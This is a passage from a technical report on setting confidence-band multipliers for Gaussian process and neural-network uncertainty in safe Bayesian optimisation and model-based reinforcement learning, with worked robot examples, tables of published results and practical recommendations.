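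More data do not always correct a fitted length scale. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, explain why fitted length scales tend to be too long. A typical draw from the Gaussian process varies at a similar rate everywhere, so a smooth stretch of the function counts as evidence that the whole function is smooth. But a function in the RKHS can be nearly straight apart from one sharp bump. Averaging over many plausible length scales does not solve this, because such functions are improbable under the model. Wang and de Freitas (2014), in *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters*, also warn that maximising the marginal likelihood can easily go wrong when there are few evaluations.

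### Enlarging the class of functions over time

Berkenkamp and colleagues start from a guess $\ell_0$ and $B_0$ and make the assumptions weaker as the trials go on:

$$\ell_t=\ell_0/g(t) , \qquad B_t=b(t)\,g(t)^d\,B_0 ,$$

where $d$ is the number of settings and $g$ and $b$ are growing functions. $B$ has to rise along with $g$ because shortening the length scale increases the norm of a given function. By an inequality they cite, halving $\ell$ for all $d$ settings multiplies the norm by at most $2^{d/2}$. Their factor of $2^d$ is thus larger than necessary.

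If $g$ and $b$ grow without limit, the class eventually contains $f^*$. Until then, the band may miss $f^*$, and each trial can lose up to $2\lVert f^*\rVert_k$ of reward. Afterwards the usual analysis applies, but the regret bound is larger because the class is larger than necessary. With a squared exponential kernel and four settings, halving the length scale multiplies the bound on the information gain by 16. The total regret still grows more slowly than the number of trials if $g$ and $b$ grow slowly enough.

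Berkenkamp and colleagues allow growth rates such as $g(t)=b(t)=\log t$. If the initial length scale is ten times too long, this schedule needs about 22,000 trials to correct it. For practical use, they have the program adjust the growth rate using a target curve for the total regret. Whenever the estimated regret falls below the curve, the program enlarges the class and explores more.

This was tested on a function with one bump that contains the maximum, using ten random starts. A standard method that samples plausible length scales overestimated them by a factor of about two and got stuck at a local optimum. The growing classes found settings close to the best one, but incurred more regret than a program that knew the true constants.

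Berkenkamp and colleagues' formulas need two corrections before anyone uses them for confidence bands. Their formula for beta has $4R$ in front of the square root instead of the standard $R/\lambda$. With $\lambda=R$, as in their model, this makes beta too small when $R$ is well below 0.35. The averaging step in the standard proof also requires a fixed kernel, so kernel changes that depend on past data need their own shares of $\delta$, although the paper says the proof carries over to them.

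This approach suits exploration in which a bad trial only wastes time. It does not give an all-time well-calibrated model, since the band can be wrong for an unknown number of trials at the start, when a safe learner most depends on it.

### Covering a range of length scales

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, assume that nature first draws the length scales from a known prior and then draws $f^*$ from the Gaussian process with those length scales. Their method has three steps:

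1. Compute the posterior distribution of the length scales given the data.
2. Find a lower limit $\ell'$ and an upper limit $\ell''$ that enclose the true length scale with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$.
3. Predict with any length scale in this range, but compute the uncertainty with $\ell'$, the shortest.

With one setting, the half-width of the band is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell''}{\ell'}}\,\Big(c+\frac{2\lVert y_n\rVert}{\lambda}\Big)\,\sigma_{\ell'}(x) ,$$

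where $c$ is the largest multiplier needed for any single length scale in the range. The second term in the brackets covers the difference between predictions made with different length scales, and it makes the theorem nearly useless as it stands. With 100 measurements of about size 1 and $\lambda^2=0.1$, this term alone is 63. Capone and colleagues suggest replacing it with a smaller value after comparing the predictions numerically.

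The experiments replaced the theorem's multiplier with a hand-set value whose square was 2 for all methods, so the comparison tests only the uncertainty from the shortest length scale. The table shows how often the measured test outputs fell outside the band.

| Data set and training points | Shortest length scale in the range | Fitted length scale | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
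| Boston house prices, 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Wine quality, 200 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 1% | 97% | Not computed |

The robot-arm results show how badly a fitted kernel can fail with 21 inputs, even with 10,000 data points. The absolute rates are harder to interpret because some misses are due to noise in the test outputs, which a band for $f^*$ doesn't account for. This could explain why the Boston result gets worse with more data.

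The guarantee is Bayesian, so it gives little assurance for a smooth function with one sharp bump, which is rare under such a prior. Capone and colleagues note that a distribution over length scales has no direct counterpart when $f^*$ is a fixed function with bounded norm. In the later *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (2023), Capone, Hirche and Pleiss keep the fitted prediction but choose separate hyperparameters for the uncertainty, to make the intervals as narrow as possible while still reaching the desired coverage on data. That coverage holds on average over inputs, not for the whole function at once.

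### When the kernel is wrong

For a fixed function, it is safer to choose a length scale that is too short than one that is too long. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, point out that with the squared exponential kernel the bound stays valid if the model's length scale is shorter than the true one, provided $B$ bounds the norm under the kernel with the shorter length scale. For the robot, halving $\ell$ from 1 to 0.5 means raising $B$ from 2 to at most 2.83. The half-width grows only from 1.6 to 1.8 at the tried setting $x=0$, but from 3.4 to 6.0 at the untried setting $x=1$, so the program can infer less about settings it has not tried.

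They also cover the case where the assumed kernel differs from the true one by a small amount $\tilde\epsilon$. After $n$ trials, their correction raises the noise variance from $\lambda^2$ to $\lambda^2+n\tilde\epsilon$, enlarges $\sigma_n$ and adds an offset that depends on the size of the measurements. With $\lambda^2=0.1$ and $\tilde\epsilon=0.01$, the noise variance grows to 1.1 after 100 trials, so the correction is practical only for short runs or a very accurate kernel.

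A different assumption is that $f^*$ is not in the RKHS at all, but lies within $\epsilon$ of some function in it with norm at most $B$. In this case, as Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, point out, the standard bands are no longer valid. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, add a term to the multiplier that in the notation used here is

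$$\epsilon\sqrt n/\lambda .$$

Each measurement can have an extra error of up to $\epsilon$, and these errors can all push the prediction in the same direction. They change the prediction by at most $\epsilon\sqrt n\,\sigma_n(x)/\lambda$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the earlier bound on the sum of squared weights for fixed inputs. The band for $f^*$ needs a further $\epsilon$ on each side, because $f^*(x)$ can differ from the RKHS function by that much.

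For $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\lambda^2=0.1$, the extra term is 1.6 after 100 trials and 16 after 10,000, but $\sigma_n$ shrinks at the same time. At a setting that the robot tries repeatedly, $\sigma_n$ is about $\lambda/\sqrt n$, so the extra half-width from this term levels off at $\epsilon$. Maran and Szepesvári limit the growth further by splitting the domain into regions with separate models, so that $n$ counts only the trials in one region. But we cannot confirm $\epsilon$ from data either, since the dip at $x=1.5$ could just as well be a departure from the RKHS.

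### Estimating the norm, or learning it from related tasks

Fiedler and colleagues note that the usual numerical methods for the RKHS norm give only lower bounds, even when the function's exact values are available. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) nevertheless estimates an upper bound from the data of a single run, and a follow-up with Krishnan, *Safe Exploration in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025), adds a statistical guarantee. Any such guarantee has to assume something about the function where it has not been measured. This one relies on a comparison with randomly generated functions from the RKHS, so it can fail if $f^*$ is much rougher than those functions in a region without data.

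Data from similar problems are a better source of information about unmeasured regions. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) learn the Gaussian process prior from earlier tasks and select it by how reliable its uncertainty estimates are on those tasks.

Earlier tasks can help set the norm bound $B$. Suppose engineers know the gain function of each of 19 robots from the same production line, and the next robot is as likely as any other to have the largest norm of the 20. Then setting $B$ to the largest of the 19 known norms fails with probability at most 5%. This risk adds to $\delta$, and it is an average over robots rather than a bound for one fixed function. In practice, finitely many trials from each robot would give the engineers only lower bounds on the 19 norms. The calculation also no longer applies if the next robot has a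 new kind of foot.

### Setting beta by hand

Many programs use a constant beta instead of solving these problems. Fiedler and colleagues list published implementations of SafeOpt that set beta to 2, 3 or 4. SafeOpt is an algorithm that tries a setting only if the lower limit of the band shows that it is safe. To their knowledge, every implementation before theirs used such a heuristic.

To test how this affects the band, they generated 100 functions of norm 10 and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements for each. With beta fixed at 2, the band missed the function somewhere in 27% of cases. The rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions. This may be partly because they took the measurements from $[0,1]$ but checked the band on $[-2,2]$. $\sigma_n$ is 1 far from all the data, so setting beta to 2 means assuming that the function stays between $-2$ and $2$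 there.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10, with 20 trials per run. The last row of the table shows their own alternative, which uses a limit on the slope. Performance is the value at the predicted best safe setting, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the maximum is 100%.

| Method | Runs with an unsafe trial | The same for the worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
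|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, $B=2.5$ | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, $B=10$ (true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, $B=20$ | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Slope limit | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

Fixing beta by hand can be justified. The valid formula prevented 30% of runs from starting even with the exact norm, which nobody knows in practice. SafeOpt has worked on real robots with constant values of beta. Berkenkamp and colleagues report that values of 2 or 3 often work well once the measurements are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. If the function resembles a draw from the Gaussian process, 2 is close to the usual 95% multiplier for a single input. For a program that only searches for a good setting, a band that is too narrow may reduce the reward but does no damage.

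A constant is hardest to justify where a failure does serious damage, because choosing a good one takes trial and error, and a robot may break in the first unsafe trial. The 4% average also includes functions for which the method fails in more than a quarter of runs, and the user can't tell beforehand whether theirs is one of them. Even with $B$ set to a quarter of its true value, the formula had about a fifth as many unsafe runs here as the constant, with the same final performance.

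A constant beta is therefore a reasonable tuning parameter for exploration, but nobody should report it as a confidence level for the whole band.

### A slope limit in place of the norm bound

The alternative of Fiedler and colleagues separates safety from the Gaussian process. It assumes that the function is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds a known $L$, and that the noise never exceeds a known $E$. After measuring $y$ at $x$, the program may try any setting $x'$ with

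$$y-E-L\,|x'-x| \ge h ,$$

where $h$ is the lowest acceptable value. Suppose the robot must not drop below a gain of $-1$, with $L=1$ and $E=0.3$. The measurement of 0.6 at $x=2$ then certifies all settings within 1.3 units of it. If $L$ and $E$ are correct and the first setting is safe, the program never tries an unsafe setting, whatever the kernel or beta. The user can tune both freely to improve exploration.

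This assumption is weaker than the norm bound, since a norm bound already implies a slope limit of $B/\ell$ for the robot's kernel. An engineer can also judge a slope more easily than an RKHS norm, but a finite set of trials can confirm neither $L$ nor $B$. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues computed $L$ from the true function and added 10%, so the perfect safety record shows only that the rule works when $L$ is correct. The method also needs an upper limit $E$ on the noise, which Gaussian noise does not have, and there is no proof that the method explores well. It guarantees only that the trials are safe, so a planner that needs an all-time well-calibrated model still needs a valid beta.

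### A procedure

Overestimating the constants keeps the band valid but makes it wider. The table gives the half-width of the robot's band after two trials, starting from $B=2$, $\ell=1$, $R^2=\lambda^2=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$.

| Change | Tried setting, $x=0$ | Untried setting, $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Double $B$ | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Double $R$, same $\lambda$ | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Halve $\ell$ and raise $B$ to 2.83 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
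| Lower $\delta$ to 0.005 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

Over longer runs, a large $B$ has less effect on the band's width, but the effect of a large $R$ persists. In the one-number example with 100 measurements, doubling $R$ widens the standard band by 80%, while doubling $B$ widens it by 20%. So it makes sense to measure $R$ carefully and be generous with $B$.

1. Measure $R$ by repeating one setting. If the noise is Gaussian, 20 repeats give an upper limit of 1.37 times the sample standard deviation with 95% confidence, and the 5% risk adds to $\delta$. Repeats are less reliable for noise with rare large errors. A sensor that fails in 1% of trials shows no failure in 20 repeats with probability 82%. Durand and colleagues also have bounds that estimate the noise level as the data arrive.

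2. Fix the kernel before the first trial, with a length scale at the short end of what seems plausible. If the program has to refit it, list the candidates in advance, divide $\delta$ among them and state a norm bound for each.

3. Set $B$ above the largest value and the largest slope (times $\ell$) that seem possible, and above the norms found in related tasks if there are any. Doubling the result is affordable in a long exploration run. In safe learning it may stop the program from starting, and a slope limit is then the better option if someone can justify one.

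4. Compute $\underline{B}_n$ after every trial. If it exceeds $B$, stop any safety-critical trials, check the sensor and raise $B$. A low value of $\underline{B}_n$ is no reason to reduce $B$.

5. Try a few settings in the largest gaps between trials, if that is safe. This is the only step that can reveal an unexpected dip.

Others can judge the result only if the record contains the kernel and its length scale, the values of $B$, $R$, $\lambda$ and $\delta$ with their units, and the reason for each choice. The record should show whether the user made these choices before or after seeing data, and list every kernel the user tried and abandoned. It should also include the final $\underline{B}_n$, the largest gap between tried settings, and whether the user computed beta from a formula or set it by hand.

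## Getting a mean and an epistemic uncertainty from ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

The formulas for beta so far apply to Gaussian processes, which become impractical with many measurements or many input dimensions. For 100,000 recorded transitions of a robot, the kernel matrix takes up 80 gigabytes, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of transitions. Standard kernels compare inputs by distance, and the pixel-by-pixel distance between two camera images is a poor measure of how similar the situations they show are.

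Neural networks can handle large datasets and images, and there are several ways to get a mean $\mu_n$ and an epistemic uncertainty $\sigma_n$ from them. However, no theorem gives a beta for the networks in common use.

A surprising result increases the networks' estimated uncertainty if they fit it in different ways. This is an advantage over a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, whose uncertainty cannot increase in this way.

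### The ensemble formulas

A deep ensemble consists of $m$ networks with the same architecture, trained separately on the same task. For each input $x$, network $i$ outputs a prediction $h_i(x)$ and a noise variance $\nu_i^2(x)$. Rothfuss and colleagues combine the outputs as follows:

$$\mu(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m h_i(x), \qquad \sigma^2(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \big(h_i(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2, \qquad \bar\nu^2(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \nu_i^2(x) .$$

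The disagreement $\sigma(x)$ serves as the epistemic uncertainty, and the average noise variance $\bar\nu^2(x)$ as the aleatoric part. A measurement drawn from a randomly chosen member has variance $\sigma^2(x)+\bar\nu^2(x)$.

The table shows invented predictions of five members for the walking robot, at the familiar setting $x=0$ and at $x=5$, far from all trials.

| Member | Gain at $x=0$ | Noise variance at $x=0$ | Gain at $x=5$ | Noise variance at $x=5$ |
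|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.10 | $-0.4$ | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.10 | $-0.5$ | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Disagreement $\sigma$ | 0.026 | | 0.68 | |

The epistemic uncertainty is 26 times as large at $x=5$ as at $x=0$. The standard deviation of the next measurement is only 2.5 times as large, 0.78 against 0.32, because noise makes up most of the variance at $x=0$. The predicted noise variances at $x=5$ are also uncertain, since no member was trained on data there.

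Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show the difference with an ensemble fitted to data whose noise is strongest in the middle of the input range. The total uncertainty peaks in the middle, although data are plentiful there, while a measure based on disagreement rises only where data are missing.

The separation is less accurate when the networks fit badly. If none of them can fit a sharp dip in the robot's gain, training tends to raise the predicted noise around the dip to account for the large errors. The ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty then includes error that a better model could remove.

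### How much five members can tell

Most of the systems discussed below use five members, which is a small sample for estimating a standard deviation. Suppose the members are ideal, meaning that at a given input their predictions and $f^*(x)$ are all independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution. The disagreement of five members is then between 0.31 and 1.49 times the correct standard deviation in 95% of cases.

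This error makes the band less reliable. A band with a beta of 2 misses $f^*(x)$ in 5% of cases when the mean and standard deviation are exact, in 7% when they are estimated from 20 ideal members, and in 18% when they are estimated from five. With five members, 95% coverage at a single input would require a beta of 3.4, and allowing for other inputs, other outputs or repeated looks would require a larger one.

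### What makes the members differ

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the usual method, which trains every member on the same data but with different random initial network weights and a different random data order. A second method samples the measurements with replacement for each member, or weights the measurements randomly. A third method adds artificial noise to the measured values, drawn separately for each member.

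Resampling and artificial noise make ensemble members disagree close to the data, but they may create almost no disagreement elsewhere. In the walking robot example, suppose each member is a kernel ridge regression, whose solution is the Gaussian process mean $\mu_n$, and fits the same two trials with its own artificial noise of variance $\lambda^2=0.1$. With many such members, the disagreement compares with the exact $\sigma_2$ as follows.

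| Setting | Artificial noise only | Exact $\sigma_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x=0$, tried | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| $x=1$, between the trials | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| $x=5$, far away | 0.003 | 1.00 |

The ensemble is nearly perfect at the tried setting. At $x=5$ all members return to zero, and the disagreement is 300 times too small.

Randomised priors solve this problem. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each member its own random function $g_i$, which stays fixed during training. The member learns only the difference between $g_i$ and the data. For kernel ridge regression, the resulting prediction is

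$$h_i(x) = g_i(x) + k_n(x)^\top (K_n+\lambda^2 I)^{-1}\big(y_n+\tilde\varepsilon_i-g_i(X_n)\big) ,$$

where $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ is the artificial noise and $g_i(X_n)$ lists the values of $g_i$ at the tried inputs. If $g_i$ is a draw from the Gaussian process prior, $h_i$ is an exact draw from the posterior. Far from the data the second term vanishes, so the members disagree as much as their priors do. With neural networks, $g_i$ is an untrained network with random weights and the result is no longer exact.

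Different starting weights work partly like randomised priors, because some of the initial function remains after training at inputs far from the data. How much remains depends on the architecture, the scale of the starting weights and the length of training, and few users choose these settings for their effect on $\sigma$.

Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, shows how much a prior can matter in DeepSea, a grid game in which only one sequence of 20 left-or-right moves leads to the reward. A learner that only reweighted its past data never found the reward in ten runs of 10,000 episodes. An ensemble of 20 members with randomised priors solved the game in about 5,200 episodes, and Vashishtha's own method, which adds 50 invented transitions to the data, took about 600. The invented transitions carry rewards between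 0 and 1, which makes unvisited states look attractive as well as uncertain, so the result can't be credited to better uncertainty alone and is also evidence for optimism.

### How all members can be wrong together

A member's error has a part $b(x)$ that all members share and a part $e_i(x)$ of its own:

$$h_i(x) = f^*(x) + b(x) + e_i(x) .$$

The disagreement measures only the spread of the $e_i$. Adding members averages out the $e_i$ but leaves the shared error $b(x)$ in the mean. With a very large ensemble, the band therefore contains $f^*(x)$ only if beta is at least $|b(x)|$ divided by the standard deviation of the $e_i(x)$. The all-time condition requires this at every input.

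Shared errors have many sources, such as too little training, a bad choice of inputs or a faulty sensor. The most dangerous is a region without data in which all members extrapolate alike. In the example of the robot's hidden dip, the true gain is $-3$ at 1.5, but the measured gains at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are all zero. Five smooth networks will probably all predict a gain close to zero at 1.5. If their disagreement there is 0.05, beta would have to be about 60 for the interval to reach the true gain. A randomised prior with enough variation between the trials would increase the disagreement, but the user would again have to guess how abruptly the function can change.

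### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ over the weights $\theta$, often an independent Gaussian for each weight. Given the data $D$, the posterior distribution is

$$p(\theta\mid D) \propto p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta) .$$

The mean prediction is the average of $h_\theta(x)$ over this distribution, and $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of $h_\theta(x)$. If the prior described the unknown function well, these would be the right quantities in the Bayesian sense. But a prior over hundreds of thousands of weights is hard to relate to what an engineer knows about a robot. The posterior also has no closed form, so programs approximate it, and each approximation distorts $\sigma$ differently.

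**Variational inference** approximates the posterior by the closest distribution in a simple family, usually one in which all weights are independent. Assuming independence can make $\sigma$ far too small away from the data. For example, suppose the model is a straight line, $f(x)=w_0+w_1x$, each weight has prior variance 2, and the data are five measurements at $x=1$ with noise variance 0.1. The data determine the sum $w_0+w_1$ well but leave the difference almost free, so the exact $\sigma$ is 0.14 at $x=1$ and 2.0 at $x=-1$, where there are no data. The best approximation with independent weights gives 0.20 at both inputs, which is slightly too large at $x=1$ and ten times too small at $x=-1$.

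Networks have the same problem in gaps between groups of data. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If all weights are independent Gaussians, the variance of the output at the origin is at most the sum of the variances at any two inputs on opposite sides of it. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 at a group of data on each side of the origin, it can be at most about 0.14 at the origin, however wide the gap.

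Dropout is related to variational inference but takes less computation. The program randomly switches off hidden units each time it repeats a prediction, and uses the spread of the results as $\sigma$. This spread depends on the chosen dropout rate, and if that rate is fixed, more data do not necessarily shrink the spread to zero.

**The Laplace approximation** trains one network as usual, then fits a Gaussian to the posterior around the trained weights, using the curvature of the training loss. It leaves out other sets of weights that fit the data equally well but may make different predictions far from the data.

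A popular shortcut treats only the last layer as uncertain and the rest of the network as known. The model is then a linear regression on the features from the earlier layers. Suppose these features for the robot are 1 and $\max(0,2-x)$. At $x=5$ they have the same values as at the tried setting $x=2$, so with unit prior variances and $\lambda^2=0.1$ the epistemic uncertainty is 0.30 at both settings, whereas the Gaussian process gave almost 1 at $x=5$. The shortcut can also make the uncertainty too large, because a feature such as $\max(0,x)$ increases with $x$ and makes $\sigma$ grow without limit. Vashishtha reports that a last-layer method never solved DeepSea in ten runs.

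**Particle methods** train several networks together and add a force that keeps them apart. In Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), each network moves towards weights that fit the data and away from the weights of the other networks. But distance between weights is a poor measure of how much two networks' functions differ, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing the function.

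Function-space versions therefore compare the networks' predictions at a sample of inputs and push those predictions apart. They also allow a prior over functions, which is easier to choose than a prior over weights. In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija and colleagues used such a method for their experiments with a toy racing car, with a prior that incorporates a rough physical simulation. The resulting $\sigma$ is controlled only near the sampled inputs, and may also omit effects that the prior excludes, such as an unusually slippery floor.

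### A test with a hole in the data

Vashishtha compared several of these methods, each with ten sampled models, on one artificial regression problem. The data lay on a ring in the plane, with none in the middle, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.30. The table shows the expected information from one more measurement in nats, the natural-logarithm unit this report uses for information gain.

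| Method | In the hole | On the data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.07 | 0.09 | 2.1 s |
| Ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 | 6.9 s |
| Dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.7 s |
| Ensemble with randomised priors | 0.54 | 0.14 | 5.4 s |
| Vashishtha's method | 1.41 | 0.18 | 5.9 s |

If the predictions are roughly Gaussian, the formula for information gain converts these numbers into values of $\sigma$. In the hole, $\sigma$ is about 0.12 for variational inference, 0.27 for the plain ensemble, 0.42 with randomised priors and 1.2 for Vashishtha's method. The true function swings between $-1$ and 1 inside the hole, so 0.12 and 0.27 look much too small.

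This is a single toy problem, run by the inventor of one of the methods, and it tests whether $\sigma$ rises in the hole, not whether a band contains the function. The winning method also spreads 50 invented data points over the whole plane, with values whose standard deviation is 1.5, and its large uncertainty in the hole is mainly due to that choice. Still, the failure of variational inference agrees with the theorem of Foong and colleagues, and the gain from randomised priors agrees with the kernel example above.

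### What the published systems use

Three systems from earlier sections show how far practice is from the theory of beta. HAMBO, by Rothfuss and colleagues, bounds a controller's performance from existing data. OPAX is the exploration algorithm in the 2023 paper by Sukhija and colleagues, and SOMBRL adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward.

| System and task | Hidden layers | Networks | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
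| HAMBO | 4 of 256 units | 5 particles | Replaced by a recalibration factor |
| OPAX, pendulum | 2 of 256 | 7 | 2 |
| OPAX, mountain car | 2 of 128 | 5 | 1 |
| OPAX, reaching arm | 2 of 256 | 5 | 1 |
| OPAX, swimmer and cheetah | 4 of 256 | 5 | 2 |
| OPAX, moving blocks | 3 of 256 | 5 | None |
| SOMBRL, robot states | 2 of 256 or 512 | 5 | Replaced by a bonus weight |
| SOMBRL, camera images and video games | 2 of 512 | 5 | Replaced by a bonus weight |

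OPAX uses a constant beta, although in the theory behind it beta can grow with the number of episodes. Even with ideal members, an interval built from five networks with a beta of 1 would miss the true value at a given input 46% of the time. For the task with blocks, the planner picks one of the five networks at each step, so it doesn't use beta.

SOMBRL adjusts the bonus weight automatically in most experiments. On the toy car, the weight fell from 0.5 to zero over the first ten episodes. When the inputs are images, a separate network first compresses them, and the five ensemble members predict the compressed state. Their disagreement measures uncertainty about that state and cannot reflect information the compression discarded.

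HAMBO calls its model a Bayesian neural network, but two of its settings suggest that the model behaves much like an ordinary ensemble. The first is the prior. Rothfuss and colleagues give every weight a prior standard deviation of 1, then raise the prior to the power 0.0001 or 0.01, depending on the task. This is equivalent to a standard deviation of 100 or 10, so the prior has little influence.

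The second is the force that keeps the five particles apart, which is proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^2/20\big)$$

and to the distance between the weights. A network with four layers of 256 units has about 200,000 weights. With common ways of drawing the starting weights, the squared distance between two such networks is at least several hundred, which makes the exponential smaller than one in ten billion. Unless training brings the networks much closer together, they hardly affect each other.

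As printed in the appendix, the formula for HAMBO's adjusted predictions shifts the mean by a multiple of the epistemic variance $\sigma^2$, whereas the definition of the plausible set uses the standard deviation $\sigma$. Where $\sigma$ is 0.1, using $\sigma^2$ makes the shift ten times smaller.

Using an ensemble can add only modestly to training time. Sukhija and colleagues report that 100,000 training steps in *SOMBRL* took 13.7 minutes with five members and 9.6 minutes with one. With images, the five small networks raised the time only from 42 to 46 minutes, because most of the computation happens outside the ensemble.

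### Wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

There is a theory that does provide a beta for neural networks, but only for extremely wide ones. It starts from the gradient $g(x)$ of the network's output with respect to its weights. If the weights change only slightly during training, the network is nearly linear in them:

$$h_\theta(x) \approx h_{\theta_0}(x) + g(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0) ,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the starting weights. The products $g(x)^\top g(x')$, suitably scaled, define the neural tangent kernel. As the width of the layers goes to infinity, this kernel approaches a fixed limit and training becomes kernel regression with it. The theory of the earlier sections then applies, with the epistemic uncertainty

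$$\sigma_n^2(x) = \lambda^2\,g(x)^\top\Big(\lambda^2 I+\sum_{i=1}^n g(x_i)g(x_i)^\top\Big)^{-1}g(x) .$$

Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, use this uncertainty to choose actions and prove a regret bound for finite but very wide networks. Kassraie and Krause (2022), in *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret*, point out that this bound may grow as fast as the number of trials, in which case it guarantees nothing. They show that for a fully connected ReLU network with $d$ inputs, the information gain $\gamma_n$ grows at most like $n^{(d-1)/d}$, up to logarithmic factors. When $d$ exceeds 2, the estimate $\gamma_n/\sqrt n$ for the width of the band therefore doesn't guarantee that the band narrows as $n$ grows.

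Kassraie and Krause still prove that the average regret goes to zero, using an algorithm that separates its data into stages. Their bound shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/(2d)}$. With four inputs, 100 times as much data reduces the bound by a factor of 1.8. The simulated humanoid in *SOMBRL* has 88 inputs, counting state and motor commands, so the same increase in data would reduce the bound by less than 3%.

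Several assumptions separate these theorems from the networks in the table above:

- The width has to grow with a high power of the number of trials, far beyond 256 or 512 units.
- The weights have to stay close to their starting values. Networks in practice owe much of their success to learning new features, which changes the kernel.
- $f^*$ must have a bounded norm in the RKHS of the neural tangent kernel, and this bound is as hard to find as any other $B$.
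- The uncertainty comes from gradients, not from disagreement. For 200,000 weights, the matrix in the formula has 40 billion entries, so Zhou and colleagues keep only its diagonal in their experiments, which the proof does not cover.

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) gives the closest result for ensembles. In the limit of infinite width, ensemble members are draws from a Gaussian process posterior if each receives an additional random function that stays fixed, much like a randomised prior. This is not true of an ordinary ensemble. A bound for every fixed function of norm at most $B$ would still need the larger beta from the earlier sections.

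### Results on ensembles from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers justify ensembles in several ways, but none of those discussed here gives a beta. *JUCAL* (2026), which deals with classifiers, repeats an argument about the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Because this loss is convex, an ensemble's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members. If one of two members gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, their average loss is 1.20, while the ensemble's loss is 0.69. If both give it 0.01, averaging changes nothing, so the inequality doesn't guarantee a good prediction.

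*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) shows that a deep ensemble is equivalent to a Bayesian neural network whose prior is completely flexible and fitted to the data. The best-fitting prior puts all its probability on the weights that explain the data best, and the ensemble members are such weights if training succeeds. This Bayesian interpretation is weak because a prior fitted to the same data has an extreme form of the flaw that a fitted kernel has. It gives probability zero to every function except the ensemble members, and $f^*$ is almost certainly not one of them.

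Caron and colleagues prove that as a Bayesian learner collects data, the expected information from further data goes to zero. They also show that, for an ensemble, this expected information equals a measure of the members' disagreement. Together, these results do not give a guarantee for ensembles, because the equality assumes the members are draws from the posterior, and the convergence proof assumes a true posterior whose prior allows for functions close to $f^*$. Members that share an error could eventually agree perfectly and still be wrong.

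### Choosing a model

With up to a few thousand measurements and a few inputs, a Gaussian process is the best choice because it is the only option here with a usable formula for beta. At 5,000 measurements, its kernel matrix takes only 200 megabytes.

For larger problems, an ensemble of five to ten networks is a sensible default. Randomised priors are worth adding whenever the program will use $\sigma$ away from the data, since they need only one extra untrained network per member. If only one network is feasible, a last-layer method takes little compute and is quick to update, but its uncertainty is trustworthy only where the features distinguish new inputs from old ones. A function-space method makes sense if a reasonable simulator can serve as the prior. Variational inference with independent weights is hard to recommend where $\sigma$ matters in gaps between the data.

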